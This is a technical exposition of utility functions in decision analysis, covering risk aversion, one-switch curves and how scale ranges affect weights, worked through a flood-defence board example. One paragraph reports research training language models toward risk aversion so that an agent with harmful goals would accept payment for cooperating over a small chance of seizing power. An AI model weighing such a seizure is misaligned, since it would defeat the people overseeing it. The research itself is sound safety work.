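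The exponential makes these results easy to calculate, but it does not cause them. Rabin proved that anyone who maximises expected utility, has diminishing marginal utility and always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also turn down any even chance of losing $1,000, whatever the gain. Refusing the small bet means valuing each of the next $110, on average, at no more than 10/11 of the value of each of the last $100. If the person would refuse it again when $210 richer, the value of a dollar falls by at least another eleventh. Because this value shrinks geometrically, even an enormous gain adds little utility.

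Gelman (2005) suggests the name "translation invariance" for Rabin's key assumption, that people refuse the small bet over a wide range of wealth. With an exponential utility, a single refusal implies this, because the person makes the same choice at every level of wealth. Someone who becomes less cautious as they get richer might refuse the bet now and accept it later, but their caution would have to fall quickly to avoid Rabin's conclusion. Rabin considers a person who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 only while their wealth is below $350,000. At $340,000, this person would still refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

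Replacing the exponential with another utility function for total wealth therefore does not solve Rabin's problem. Rabin attributes people's caution about small bets to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would welcome an equal gain. Wakker (2019) reports an experiment that supports this kind of explanation. Its results suggest that the paradox arises because people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point, and show no contribution from the way people weigh probabilities.

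Gains are limited on an index that runs from 0 to 1, so absurd results are less likely. With γ = 2 and an index of 0.5, the board would accept a gamble with even chances of reaching 1 and of losing up to 0.245 (about $49m). That seems a reasonable limit for a public body.

The index's limited range does not prevent excessive risk aversion if the analyst sets γ from small bets. Suppose the board turns down an even chance of losing $1m or gaining $1.1m. The index covers $200m, so γ must be at least 18. A board with that coefficient would protect 38 homes for $96m rather than take an even chance of the ideal result or the worst. With γ = 2, the board would accept an even chance of losing $1m or gaining $1.02m. No single γ can fit both a refusal of the $1m bet and sensible choices between flood schemes. The analyst should ask about gambles as large as the decision itself and accept that the formula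 does not represent caution about much smaller ones.

### Mixtures of exponentials

Analysts who want risk aversion to fall as results improve can choose among several other curves. In *Multiattribute utility satisfying a preference for combining good with bad*, Tsetlin and Winkler favour a weighted average of exponentials. Applied to the index, it is

U = −p₁·exp(−γ₁V) − p₂·exp(−γ₂V) − …,

with every p positive. Risk aversion on the index is then an average of the γs, and each γ counts in proportion to its term's share of the slope of U. As V rises, the terms with large γs shrink fastest, so the average falls.

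Suppose the flood board's utility function is a weighted sum of two exponential index forms, with 5% of the weight on γ = 2 and 95% on γ = 10. Its risk aversion on the index falls from 9.9 at the worst result to 6.8 at the level of the safe scheme and 2.2 at the ideal. This board prefers the safe scheme, but it would switch to the risky one if a grant cut the cost of each scheme by the same amount and that amount was more than about $16m. Under a constant γ, no such grant could change the choice.

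With several objectives, each exponential can have its own coefficient for each objective:

U = −Σₖ pₖ·exp(−aₖ₁x₁ − … − aₖₙxₙ).

Risk aversion on any objective falls as that objective improves. Tsetlin and Winkler show that, under certain restrictions, it also falls as the other objectives improve. This happens when the exponentials with the highest risk aversion on homes also have the highest on money. The board in the example meets this condition. If it protected 500 homes for $100m, it would give up about 23 homes to avoid a coin toss between 100 more and 100 fewer. If protecting the 500 homes cost nothing, it would give up only about 8.

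Analysts can also interpret a mixture of exponentials as uncertainty about the risk coefficient. *Investment Decisions When Utility Depends on Wealth and Other Attributes* (2019) treats risk aversion as random and recovers many familiar utility functions by varying its distribution. For example, if the coefficient has a gamma distribution with shape k and scale θ, averaging the exponentials gives the power function −(1 + θx)^(−k). Its risk aversion, (k + 1)θ/(1 + θx), falls as x rises.

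A mixture of two exponentials requires the board to settle two coefficients and the weight between them, rather than a single coefficient. Even quite small weights affect the middle and upper parts of the scale, and few boards could say whether the milder exponential should get 5% or 10%. At 10%, the board in the example would choose the risky scheme without any grant.

### Preferences that switch at most once

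A mixture of two exponentials has a convenient property. Suppose a sure amount δ is added to every result of two gambles. The difference between their expected utilities is

A·exp(−γ₁δ) + B·exp(−γ₂δ) = exp(−γ₁δ)·[A + B·exp(−(γ₂ − γ₁)δ)],

where A and B depend on the gambles. The bracket can only rise or only fall as δ grows, so the difference changes sign at most once. The board may move from the safe scheme to the risky one as its position improves, but it will never move back.

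David Bell introduced this one-switch rule for wealth in 1988. Li (2022), in *One-switch Utility Functions and Applications*, reviews the functions that satisfy it. Linear and exponential functions never switch. Bell found four families that can switch once:

- a quadratic, ax² + bx + c
- a sum of two exponentials, a·exp(bx) + c·exp(dx)
- a linear function plus an exponential, ax + b·exp(cx)
- a linear function times an exponential, (ax + b)·exp(cx)

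*Constant Exchange Risk Properties* arrives at the same four, together with the linear and exponential functions, from a generalisation of constant risk aversion.

The one-switch rule excludes some popular utility functions. In one of Li's examples, a gambler with logarithmic utility chooses between two options. Option A pays $10,000 with probability 0.2 and $1,000 otherwise. Option B pays $3,000 with probability 0.9 and loses $2,000 otherwise. With $2,500 in wealth, the gambler chooses A, because B could take most of their money. With $5,000 they choose B, and with $10,000 they return to A, which has the higher average payoff. This pattern is easy to understand, so the one-switch rule is a simplification and hardly a requirement of rationality.

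Two of the four families are poor candidates for a cautious board. The quadratic and the linear function times an exponential both imply that risk aversion rises with wealth. A linear function plus an exponential can behave better. With u = x − b·exp(−cx) and positive b and c, the expected utility of adding a gamble X to wealth x is

x + E[X] − b·exp(−cx)·E[exp(−cX)].

The person weighs the average gain against a measure of risk, E[exp(−cX)], which matters less as wealth rises. If the person switches gambles at a higher wealth, the newly preferred gamble always has the higher average gain. Bell and Fishburn's *Strong One-Switch Utility* gives a stricter one-switch condition that singles out this family.

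Tsetlin and Winkler (2012), in *Multiattribute One-Switch Utility*, extend the rule to several objectives and show that a sum of two multiattribute exponentials can approximate every function that satisfies it. Their version of the linear function plus an exponential is

U = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ + b·exp(d₁x₁ + … + dₙxₙ).

This form changes the trade-offs between sure outcomes, as well as the attitude to risk, unless the d's are proportional to the c's. With b and the d's negative, the exponential dominates when results are poor, so the trade-off rates are close to the ratios of the d's, and they approach the ratios of the c's as results improve. An analyst who wants to keep the price of a home fixed at $0.1m must make the two sets proportional, which is the same as applying a one-switch function to V.

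A similar idea applies when utility independence fails between objectives. Abbas and Bell (2011), in *One-Switch Independence for Multiattribute Utility Functions*, propose that the preference between any two gambles on objective x may switch at most once as objective y improves. A utility function with this property is

u(x, y) = g₀(y) + g₁(y)·[f₁(x) + φ(y)·f₂(x)],

where g₁ is positive and φ either only rises or only falls. Utility independence is the special case in which φ is constant. The flood board could then prefer a sure 380 homes to a coin toss between 1,000 and none when the scheme is expensive, and prefer the coin toss when it is cheap. The analyst has to find an additional curve for homes and another for cost. Abbas and Bell (2012), in *One-Switch Conditions for Multiattribute Utility Functions*, offer a series of stricter conditions that reduce this work by specifying more of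 the form.

### The double exponential and the logarithm

Other alternatives keep the additive index and put a different curve on top. *Double-Exponential Utility Functions* relaxes utility independence in a way that still guarantees an additive index, and identifies the curves that remain possible. The curve it recommends is

U = −exp(b·exp(−cV)), with b and c positive.

The utility function's risk aversion is c·(1 + b·exp(−cV)), which falls from c·(1 + b) at the worst result towards c as V rises. The board would become less cautious as results improved, but would still be averse to risk. For example, with b = 4 and c = 2, the board would choose the risky flood scheme, but a levy of more than about $13m on both schemes would make it choose the safe one.

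*Multiattribute Risk Linearity* (Harvey, 1993) assumes a condition on how risk attitude toward one objective depends on the levels of the others. This condition leads to a logarithmic utility function, which the analyst can assess with no more indifference questions than the multiplicative form. *Assessment of Risk Attitude by a Utility Dependence Condition* derives a logarithmic or power form from a related condition.

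The simplest logarithmic form is U = ln V, which Harvey derived in his earlier work on successive years. He replaced equal differences in value with equal ratios, so a coin toss between index values of 0.2 and 0.8 is worth 0.4, which is twice one and half the other. Risk aversion on the index is 1/V. With linear scores and equal weights, risk aversion on homes is

1/(homes + 1,000 × cost score).

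At 500 homes, risk aversion is 0.002 per home if the scheme costs $100m, but a third of that if it costs nothing. The logarithm therefore allows both patterns that critics want, and it has no risk coefficient.

With logarithmic utility, the weight on homes also has no effect on the board's caution when the cost is at its worst. Utility is then U = ln(w × homes/1,000), so the weight w only adds a constant. Whatever the weight, the board would accept 400 homes in place of a coin toss between 200 and 800. Harvey proves that, when the objectives are successive years, this independence holds if and only if utility is a logarithmic or power function of value. A power function, such as the square root of V, has risk aversion proportional to 1/V.

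If the worst result has a value of zero, its utility under U = ln V is minus infinity, so a board with this utility function would refuse any gamble with a chance of that result, however small. Harvey avoids this by putting the zero of the scale below any result that has an appreciable chance of happening.

The table compares the curves. The parameters are illustrative, and the sum of two exponentials is the mixture used above.

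| Curve | Utility | Risk aversion at V = 0 | At V = 0.5 | At V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | −exp(−2V) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sum of two exponentials | −exp(−2V) − 16.4·exp(−10V) | 9.9 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Linear plus exponential | V − 2·exp(−5V) | 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Double exponential | −exp(4·exp(−2V)) | 10.0 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Logarithm | ln V | unlimited | 2.0 | 1.0 |

### What a constant coefficient makes unnecessary

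Defenders of the exponential can accept that people's caution varies and still prefer a constant coefficient, because it lets the analyst ignore, among other things, the zero point of the scale. Suppose the board applies a logarithm to its money index and assigns zero value to building no homes at a cost of $100m. The risk premium for the risky scheme is then $9m. If the board instead sets the zero point at a cost of $50m, the premium rises to $18m, although the schemes are the same. With a constant coefficient of 0.01 per million dollars, the premium is $10m in both cases. An analyst who uses the logarithm must justify the zero point, which most studies choose for convenience.

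With exponential utility, the board can also ignore its other resources and any risks independent of the decision, because they only multiply every scheme's expected utility by the same number. This is not true of the mixture of γ = 2 and γ = 10. Suppose an unrelated road project is equally likely to cost the town $20m more or $20m less than planned. Under the mixture, this risk raises the grant needed to persuade the board to choose the risky flood scheme from $16m to $26m.

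A critic could say that the board should let the town's other risks affect its choice of flood scheme, since a town already exposed to one risk has reason to avoid another. But the board would then need a forecast for every other project in the town before it could choose. An exponential utility function reduces this burden without removing it. If bad ground would delay both a road project and the flood defence, the board still has to consider the two related risks together.

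Researchers have used the same argument to choose a coefficient for AI agents. Following a proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*) trained language models towards a constant risk aversion of 0.01 per dollar. The hope is that an agent with harmful goals would rather accept a modest payment for cooperating than take a small chance of seizing far more. At this coefficient, a coin toss between $100 and nothing is worth about $38, and a sure $70 is better than an even chance of any sum, however large. Rabin found this implication absurd in people, but it is useful here. Constant risk aversion also lets trainers judge a choice without knowing what the agent already has or expects to receive. Dhoot and colleagues trained four models to behave as if they had been given a written description of a risk-averse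 character. These models performed competitively with models trained directly on the test's format, and two of the four coped better when the format changed. All four also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. The utility function covers only money, and the researchers used GPU hours and lives saved only to test whether the risk aversion carried over.

### How far the approximation stretches

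Any smooth utility function is close to an exponential over a narrow enough range, so a constant coefficient may be good enough even for someone whose risk aversion falls. Suppose the flood board's true utility is the logarithm of its money index, and the index is zero at no homes for $100m. Its risk tolerance at the safe scheme is then $100m. The risky scheme is worth $15m more than the safe one under this utility and $14m more under an exponential with the same tolerance, even though the risky scheme's results are $90m apart.

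The logarithmic and exponential boards disagree when a loss would take their wealth close to zero. The logarithmic board would be indifferent to an even chance of gaining $400m or losing $80m, while the exponential board would pay $11.5m to avoid it. Small and Bickel find the largest gaps between the certainty equivalents that different utility functions give, and use them to advise how large the uncertainties can be, relative to wealth, before an analyst must let risk aversion depend on wealth.

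Kirkwood concluded from his simulations that an exponential is accurate for many decisions, but that the analyst may need to study the decision maker's utility more closely when the possible losses are at least as large as the possible gains. Compared with the safe scheme, the risky flood scheme could gain $60m or lose $30m, so the exponential should serve the board well here.

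## How ranges and weights set the trade-offs

Most of the curves in the previous section transform the same index, which depends on its scales and weights. When the flood board gave cost and homes a weight of 0.5 each, it judged that saving $100m is as good as protecting 1,000 homes. A board member would probably tell a journalist that money and homes are equally important. Analysts disagree about whether that statement means anything. Some treat a weight as the general importance of an objective, which a board could state before it saw any figures. Others treat it as the value of moving across a stated range, and think it has no meaning without the range. The algebra supports the second group, but experiments suggest that most people answer questions about weights as the first group would.

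### From weights to prices

With linear scores, one more unit of objective i adds wᵢ/Rᵢ to the index. The number of units of objective j that would make up for losing one unit of objective i is therefore

(wᵢ/Rᵢ) / (wⱼ/Rⱼ).

This is the trade-off rate, which for the flood board is (0.5/1,000)/(0.5/100) = 0.1, the price of $0.1m per home used earlier. The rate is the same at every level of cost and protection, so on a graph of cost against homes, the lines joining equally good results are straight and parallel. Abbas calls these lines isopreference contours.

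When outcomes are uncertain, the choice also depends on γ. Writing out the scores gives

γV = γw₁x₁/R₁ + … + γwₙxₙ/Rₙ + constant,

with a minus sign for any objective, such as cost, where less is better. The constant multiplies the average of exp(−γV) by the same positive number for every scheme, so it never affects a choice. Only the products aᵢ = γwᵢ/Rᵢ matter, which are the natural-unit coefficients. Two analysts can use different ranges, weights and risk coefficients and still rank every scheme identically, as long as their products agree. Because the weights sum to one, the products and the ranges together determine everything else:

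γ = a₁R₁ + … + aₙRₙ, and wᵢ = aᵢRᵢ/γ.

If γ is zero, the products are all zero and only the ratios wᵢ/Rᵢ matter.

For the same reason, the board can move the zero point of a scale without changing any choice, as with the levy in the first section. If it measured cost from $20m to $120m instead of from $0 to $100m, the range would still be $100m and every index value would rise by 0.1. Moving only one end is different because it changes the range.

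### Correcting for a change of range

Suppose an analyst replaces the ranges Rᵢ with new ranges R′ᵢ and wants every choice to stay the same. Each product has to keep its value, so

γ′w′ᵢ = γ·wᵢR′ᵢ/Rᵢ.

The new weights must also sum to one. Adding the equations for all the objectives gives

γ′ = γS, where S = Σ wᵢR′ᵢ/Rᵢ,

and dividing by γ′ gives

w′ᵢ = (wᵢR′ᵢ/Rᵢ)/S.

When an objective's range doubles, its weight relative to the others doubles too. The risk coefficient also changes, because a unit of the index now represents a different amount of money and homes.

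Otway and Edwards (1977), in *Application of a Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique*, used the rule for the weights in a problem without uncertainty, so there was no γ to correct. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derived a version that also covers curved scores. The analyst picks two levels that lie on both the old and the new scale and divides the difference between their old scores by the difference between their new ones. This ratio, which they call T, replaces R′ᵢ/Rᵢ. If the board scored homes by the square root of the fraction protected and cut the range from 1,000 homes to 250, T would be one half, while R′ᵢ/Rᵢ would be one quarter.

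The table describes the same flood board in several ways, all with linear scores. In every row a home is worth $100,000 and the board's risk tolerance is $100m. The scales in the last row cover only the possible results of the safe and the risky scheme.

| Cost range | Range for homes | Weight on cost | Weight on homes | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| $200m | 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 3 |
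| $100m | 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3 |
| $10m | 900 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |

### A wider cost range

Suppose a consultant extends the cost scale to $200m, to leave room for more ambitious schemes, and the weights stay the same. The amount the board will pay to protect a home then doubles to (0.5/1,000)/(0.5/200) = $0.2m, or $200,000, without the board having discussed it.

On the new scale the safe scheme scores 0.75 on cost and has an index of 0.625. The risky scheme scores 0.8 on cost, so its index is 0.90 if it works and 0.45 if it does not. The board should now switch to the safe scheme at the γ that solves

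0.6·exp(−0.90γ) + 0.4·exp(−0.45γ) = exp(−0.625γ),

which is about 3.9. On the original scale the switch came at about 5.2.

A board with γ = 4.5 lies between the two. On the original scale it values the risky scheme at 0.513 and the safe one at 0.500, so it chooses the risky scheme. On the wider scale, with the same weights and the same γ, it values the risky scheme at 0.613 and the safe one at 0.625, so it chooses the safe scheme. Each dollar now counts for half as much, so the $10m that the risky scheme saves no longer makes up for the gamble on homes.

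With S = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, the corrected weights are 2/3 on cost and 1/3 on homes, and the corrected γ is 4.5 × 1.5 = 6.75. The risky scheme is then worth 0.676 and the safe one 0.667, which restores the original choice of the risky scheme. In money, it leads by $2.7m on both scales.

### Ranges taken from the options

Analysts often set the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels among the options they are considering. They then have to revise the weights whenever they add or remove an option.

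Suppose the board must choose between a sea wall that is certain to protect 900 homes for $80m and an embankment that is certain to protect 500 homes for $50m. It puts a weight of 0.6 on homes and 0.4 on cost. If each scale runs from the worse option to the better one, each scheme scores 1 on the objective where it is better and 0 on the other, so the sea wall wins by 0.6 to 0.4. It would also win if it cost $800m, because the cost scale would then run from $800m to $50m. When each of two options is better on one objective, this method always picks the one that is better on the more heavily weighted objective, however large or small the differences.

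Adding a pumping station that protects 100 homes for $80m reverses the ranking if the weights stay the same, even though both other schemes protect more homes for no more money. The new option extends the range for homes from 400 to 800, which raises the embankment's score for homes from 0 to 0.5. The embankment's index becomes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, while the sea wall's stays at 0.6. The implied price of a home has fallen from about $113,000 to about $56,000. The sea wall protects 400 more homes than the embankment for an extra $30m, or $75,000 per home, which is worth paying at the first price but not at the second. Correcting the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 restores the original price and puts the sea wall ahead again, at 0.75 to 0.625.

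The same thing happened in a mild form in Otway and Edwards's study. At a meeting on nuclear waste, ten specialists from eight countries agreed on seven objectives for judging disposal sites, with a scale for each, before any sites existed. Each specialist weighted the objectives separately. Their weights often differed, and Otway and Edwards used the averages. One of the specialists then invented six sites. On one objective, the length of the underground path from the waste to the places people use, the sites covered only 22.5% of the agreed scale. Otway and Edwards stretched the scores so that the six sites filled every scale. When the original weights were applied to the stretched scores, two pairs of sites swapped places in the ranking. The best site stayed the same, but if it had been unavailable, the uncorrected weights would have picked the wrong site from the other five.

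Some analysts instead divide each objective by its standard deviation across the options. Subtracting the mean first only moves the zero point, but the standard deviation s takes the place of the range, so the trade-off rate becomes (wᵢ/sᵢ)/(wⱼ/sⱼ). A single extreme option usually has less influence than on a scale that runs from best to worst, but the price still depends on which options are listed. With the two flood schemes the price of a home is again $113,000, and adding the pumping station lowers it to $65,000, which still reverses the ranking. Listing the pumping station twice lowers the price further, to $59,000, although the ranges do not change.

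Data-driven methods derive both the scales and the weights from the options. Wolny (2025), in *Comparison of Key Weighting Methods in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, compares eight weighting methods, three of which are "objective" in this sense: entropy weighting, CRITIC and principal component analysis. Entropy weighting gives the most weight to the objectives on which the options differ most. Data-driven weights describe the list of options but contain no information about what the board would pay to protect a home.

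Fixed ranges avoid these reversals because the price of a home stays the same whichever schemes are on the list. The board has to choose endpoints that cover any scheme it might seriously consider, and it may find them harder to picture than the schemes in front of it. If the scores are linear, a scheme that later falls outside the range causes no problem. One costing $120m would score −0.2, and the exponential utility can still be calculated at that score.

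### Ways of asking for weights

In direct weighting, the decision maker assigns numbers to the objectives, for instance by dividing 100 points among them. SMART, the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique developed by Ward Edwards, starts from a ranking, then gives the least important objective 10 points and the others proportionally more. The specialists at the nuclear waste meeting used SMART after objecting that questions about imaginary gambles were abstract, difficult and unrealistic. Their individual weights were stable, with an average correlation of 0.93 between two sessions on different days. But a person with a fixed idea of general importance would also give stable answers, so the stability is not evidence that the specialists had considered the ranges.

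Edwards and Hutton Barron later revised the method as SMARTS, which uses swing weights. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) describes the procedure, which asks about the same moves from worst to best as the common method in the first section, but gives the most valuable move 100 points and the others proportionally fewer. On the original scales, the flood board would give 100 points each to saving $100m and protecting 1,000 homes. On the wider cost scale, a consistent board would give 100 points to saving $200m and 50 to protecting the homes, which produces the corrected weights of 2/3 and 1/3 without any algebra.

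SMARTER, a further simplification, needs only the ranking of the swings and converts it into weights by a fixed formula. The usual formula averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking, which for two objectives gives 0.75 and 0.25. If the board thought that protecting 1,000 homes was slightly better than saving $100m, a home would be worth $300,000. If it thought that saving $100m was slightly better, a home would be worth about $33,000. This method is far too crude for two objectives, though its errors tend to shrink as the number of objectives grows.

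Trade-off questions present two hypothetical options that differ on two objectives, and the decision maker adjusts one level until the options are equally good. Suppose the board finds 1,000 homes for $100m exactly as good as 600 homes for $60m. The price of a home is then $40m/400, or $100,000, and the analyst can use it to work out the weights for any ranges. The answer is in dollars and homes, so a later change of scale does not affect it. However, the result can depend on which objective the analyst uses as a reference. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) tested this on 336 people and found a significant effect. Using both the most and the least important objective as references reduced it.

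The board can set a trade-off rate directly by stating how much money it would pay for an improvement, but people often take little account of how much of a good they are pricing. Baron (1997) reviews the evidence in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*. In one study, people would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. In another, people would pay 57% more to preserve 57 wilderness areas than to preserve one. A board that responded like the first group might offer $30m to protect 300 homes and $36m to protect 900, which prices a home at $100,000 or $40,000 depending on the question. Baron attributes insensitivity to ranges to the same tendency to judge how important a kind of good is and neglect how much of it is at stake. The board can guard against this by pricing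 both quantities and reconciling its answers.

These methods often disagree. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had 407 people, mostly students, use five methods to compare three jobs on two to five objectives, with each person choosing the jobs and objectives. The same job came first under every method for 69% of them, and the whole ranking was the same for 56%. Part of the disagreement arose because people tended to answer in a limited set of numbers, such as multiples of ten. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also cite a 1991 study in which weights from pricing in money did not correlate with those from any other method. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, study the tendency to give every objective the same weight. Equal weights are not neutral. For the flood board, they imply that a home is worth $100,000 or $200,000 depending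 on where the cost scale ends.

### Experiments on ranges

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people revise their weights when the ranges change. They recruited 24 psychology students, of whom four could not follow the instructions. The other 20 used SMART to weight six attributes of apartments and six of sites for a liquefied natural gas plant, with instructions to take the ranges into account. The students then weighted both sets again after the researchers had widened or narrowed the range of one attribute in each, break-ins per year for the apartments and environmental damage for the plants. Of the 40 new weights for these attributes, 19 moved in the right direction, including one that was exactly right, 16 moved in the wrong direction and five did not change.

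The required changes in this experiment were small, mostly between 0.01 and 0.05, so the researchers ran a second one with a large change. They told 69 students about a buyer who was comparing three cars on fuel economy and on how heavy they were. The cars did 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon, which the buyer scored 0, 50 and 100, and fuel economy had twice the weight of the other attribute. Then every car's mileage doubled. If each extra mile per gallon was worth as much as before, the ratio of the weights should have gone from 2:1 to 4:1. Of the 34 students asked whether the weights should change, 24 said no and five gave the right answer. The question for the other 35 made clear that a change was needed and asked for its direction, and only seven got it right.

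Some of the answers marked wrong may have been sensible. Going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons every 100 miles, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. A student who thought about fuel bills would have concluded that the gap between the best and worst cars had halved, and lowered the weight. The scores the students were given implied otherwise, but few people think of mileage that way.

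Von Nitzsch and Weber later introduced a range sensitivity index to measure how much people adjust weights when ranges change. The index takes the ratio of an objective's weight to the combined weight of all the others, and divides the actual change in this ratio by the change that the theory requires. It is 0 for someone who never adjusts and 1 for someone who adjusts fully. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, compared direct judgements of weight ratios with weights inferred by regression. People adjusted too little under both methods, but the bias was smaller with regression. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments on direct importance weights, swing weights and trade-off questions. Direct weights did not respond significantly to the range.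 Weights from the other two methods responded, but less than the theory requires.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects the values of the index from these and other experiments. The table applies them to the flood board after the cost range doubles, which should raise the ratio of the two weights from 1 to 2.

| Weights | Sensitivity index | Resulting price of a home |
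|---|---|---|
| Direct importance (Fischer) | 0.12 | $179,000 |
| Average in von Nitzsch and Weber | 0.34 | $149,000 |
| Swing (Fischer) | 0.62 | $123,000 |
| Trade-off questions (Fischer) | 0.63–0.78 | $112,000–$123,000 |
| Full adjustment | 1 | $100,000 |

Whether such errors matter depends on how close the decision is. With a risk tolerance of $100m, the board would still choose the risky scheme at every price in the table. With a tolerance of $44m, which corresponds to γ = 4.5 on the original scales, it should choose the safe scheme once a home is worth more than about $110,000. Every method in the table except full adjustment would then lead it to the wrong choice. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt found that the misjudged weights changed which option ranked best in only three of 40 cases.

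Fischer explained the differences between the methods by how far each one makes people compare values across objectives. People can rate an objective's "importance" without making any such comparison, whereas answering a trade-off question consists entirely of making one. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* supports this explanation. It tested the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method in which people say how many times more important one objective is than another, and found its weights significantly less sensitive to ranges than swing or trade-off weights. Greater sensitivity to ranges does not make trade-off weights correct, however, because in Fischer's experiments trade-off questions also gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other methods did.

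Ranges also influence choices that people make without stating any weights. *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (Somerville, 2022) reports a laboratory shopping experiment in which the average participant would pay about 17% more for a product after a seemingly irrelevant option was added. The results fit the theory that a dollar counts for less when the prices on offer are more spread out, as it does in the formula when the range grows and the weight stays fixed. *The attraction effect and its explanations* (Castillo, 2017) found the reverse in choices between gambles, where people gave more weight to attributes whose range had increased. Even if people did reliably behave like a formula with fixed weights, a flood board would have no reason to copy them, because its price for a home should not depend on an option it will never choose.

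### The case for importance weights

Several researchers have argued that if people do not adjust their weights to the range, analysts should not ask them to. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested that people who judge importance already have some plausible range in mind. Their answers would then be meaningful, provided that the analyst scaled the objectives to that range rather than to the range of the available options. Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron reached a similar view in 1991. In five of their six experiments, weights did not respond to the range. Weights did respond in the sixth, but that experiment used deliberately arbitrary scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, so people had no outside knowledge to draw on.

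Monat developed this idea into a method. The decision maker uses everything they know about such things to choose the level of each objective that scores 0 and the level that scores 10, then states importance weights without looking at the options. In Monat's example, a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 chooses between three cars priced at $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900. If the scales run from the worst to the best of these cars and the weights don't change, the cheapest car wins easily, although it is worse in every respect except its trivially lower price. It still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94, if the buyer makes 62% of the required adjustment to the weights. If $20,000 scores 0 and $12,000 scores 10, the most expensive car wins comfortably.

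He then tried both approaches on 42 students and staff at his university, using three similar cars with prices within 1% of each other. Importance weights on the wide scales put the clearly best car first for everyone. Swing weights on scales fitted to the three cars did so for 98%, but ranked the worst car above the second best for 14%, compared with none under his method. The people who made this mistake gave the $200 price difference a median swing weight of about a third, while those who avoided it gave it about a tenth. Two thirds of the participants preferred importance weights, often because they found swing weights confusing.

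The mistake looks real, since the second-best car cost only $100 more and would have saved about 24 gallons of fuel over 12,000 miles. But Monat chose cases in which scales fitted to the options were likely to fail, and he had no independent measure of what his participants would pay for a better car. His method also depends on the untested assumption that people judge importance with the same range in mind that they later name. In the car experiment, the price that participants thought deserved a score of 0 varied from $22,000 to $60,000. If two people give price and style equal weights and both call $18,000 an excellent price, but one has a worst price of $22,000 and the other $60,000, the method implies that one point of style out of ten is worth $400 to the first person and $4,200 to the second. It is at least as likely that they understood the question about prices differently as that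 their tastes differ that much.

Von Nitzsch and Weber tested the idea of a private range and found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than weights elicited over other ranges. Monat replies that von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people for the ends of their own scales. He also objects that combining wide fixed scales with swing weights counts the range twice. It does not, because the score is divided by the range, so the weight must include the range as a factor to give the right trade-off.

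Part of the resistance to changing weights may be moral. Monat suggests that people feel they are admitting to changeable values if safety gets a low weight merely because every bridge on the list is about equally safe. The feeling is reasonable, but it applies to the value of a home, not to its weight. The flood board can always value a home at $100,000 while the weight on homes moves between 0.33 and 0.90 as the scales change. So a board that will not revise its weights should fix its scales once, ask swing or trade-off questions over those scales, and check the resulting price of a home in dollars. Amos Tversky suggested a variant to Otway and Edwards in which the analyst picks two levels of each objective that are clearly different but closer together than the spread of the options, and asks about the step between them. With linear scores, any such step gives the same price.

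### Comparing risk coefficients between studies

Because γ is the sum of the products aᵢRᵢ, values from different studies can't be compared unless the ranges match. Suppose a national flood agency uses ranges of $10bn and 100,000 homes, equal weights and γ = 2. It has the same γ as the town's board and also values a home at $100,000, but its risk tolerance is $10bn, a hundred times the board's. The same board can also have a γ of 1, 2 or 3, depending on which ranges it uses from the table earlier in this section. The γ at which the board should switch to the safe scheme changes too. It is 5.2 on the original scales, 7.8 with the wider cost range and corrected weights, and 2.6 on scales that cover only the results of the two schemes.

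Carrying γ over unchanged to new scales can reverse a choice even when the weights are right. The board with γ = 4.5 on the original scales prefers the risky scheme. If an analyst refits the scales to the results of the two schemes and correctly changes the weights to 0.1 and 0.9, γ should fall to 2.25. Leaving it at 4.5 doubles the risk aversion attributed to the board. This is equivalent to γ = 9 on the original scales, which would lead to choosing the safe scheme.

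Asking the board about γ again on the new scales would avoid the error if the board answered consistently. The usual question offers a coin toss between the worst and the best result on the scales. A board with a risk tolerance of $100m should value that toss the same as a certain index of 0.283 on the original scales, 0.215 with the wider cost range, and 0.380 on the scales fitted to the two schemes. If people neglect ranges here as they do with weights, they will give much the same answer each time, and their apparent risk tolerance will grow with the scale. The experiments described above tested only weights. An analyst can avoid the problem by asking about gambles in dollars or homes, which do not depend on the ranges. A study that reports its ranges and weights along with γ lets readers convert γ into a dollar tolerance and compare it with others.

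## Whether people have one risk attitude across objectives

An analyst who has worked out a board's risk tolerance in dollars can apply it to homes only if the board has the same attitude to both kinds of risk. Dyer and Sarin conjectured that a person's risk attitude is the same across objectives once the analyst allows for diminishing value. Fleisher similarly assumed that each farmer's risk attitude is stable across decisions and over time. She attributed its apparent instability to measures that don't separate it from how much people value the outcomes.

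### What the tests compare

The researcher draws two curves for each objective. The value curve comes from questions without risk, such as which of two improvements is bigger. The utility curve comes from gambles on that objective, with the others held fixed. The researcher then plots utility against value, both scaled from 0 to 1. A straight diagonal means that diminishing value explains all the person's caution. A curve above the diagonal shows an aversion to risk itself, and one below it shows a taste for risk.

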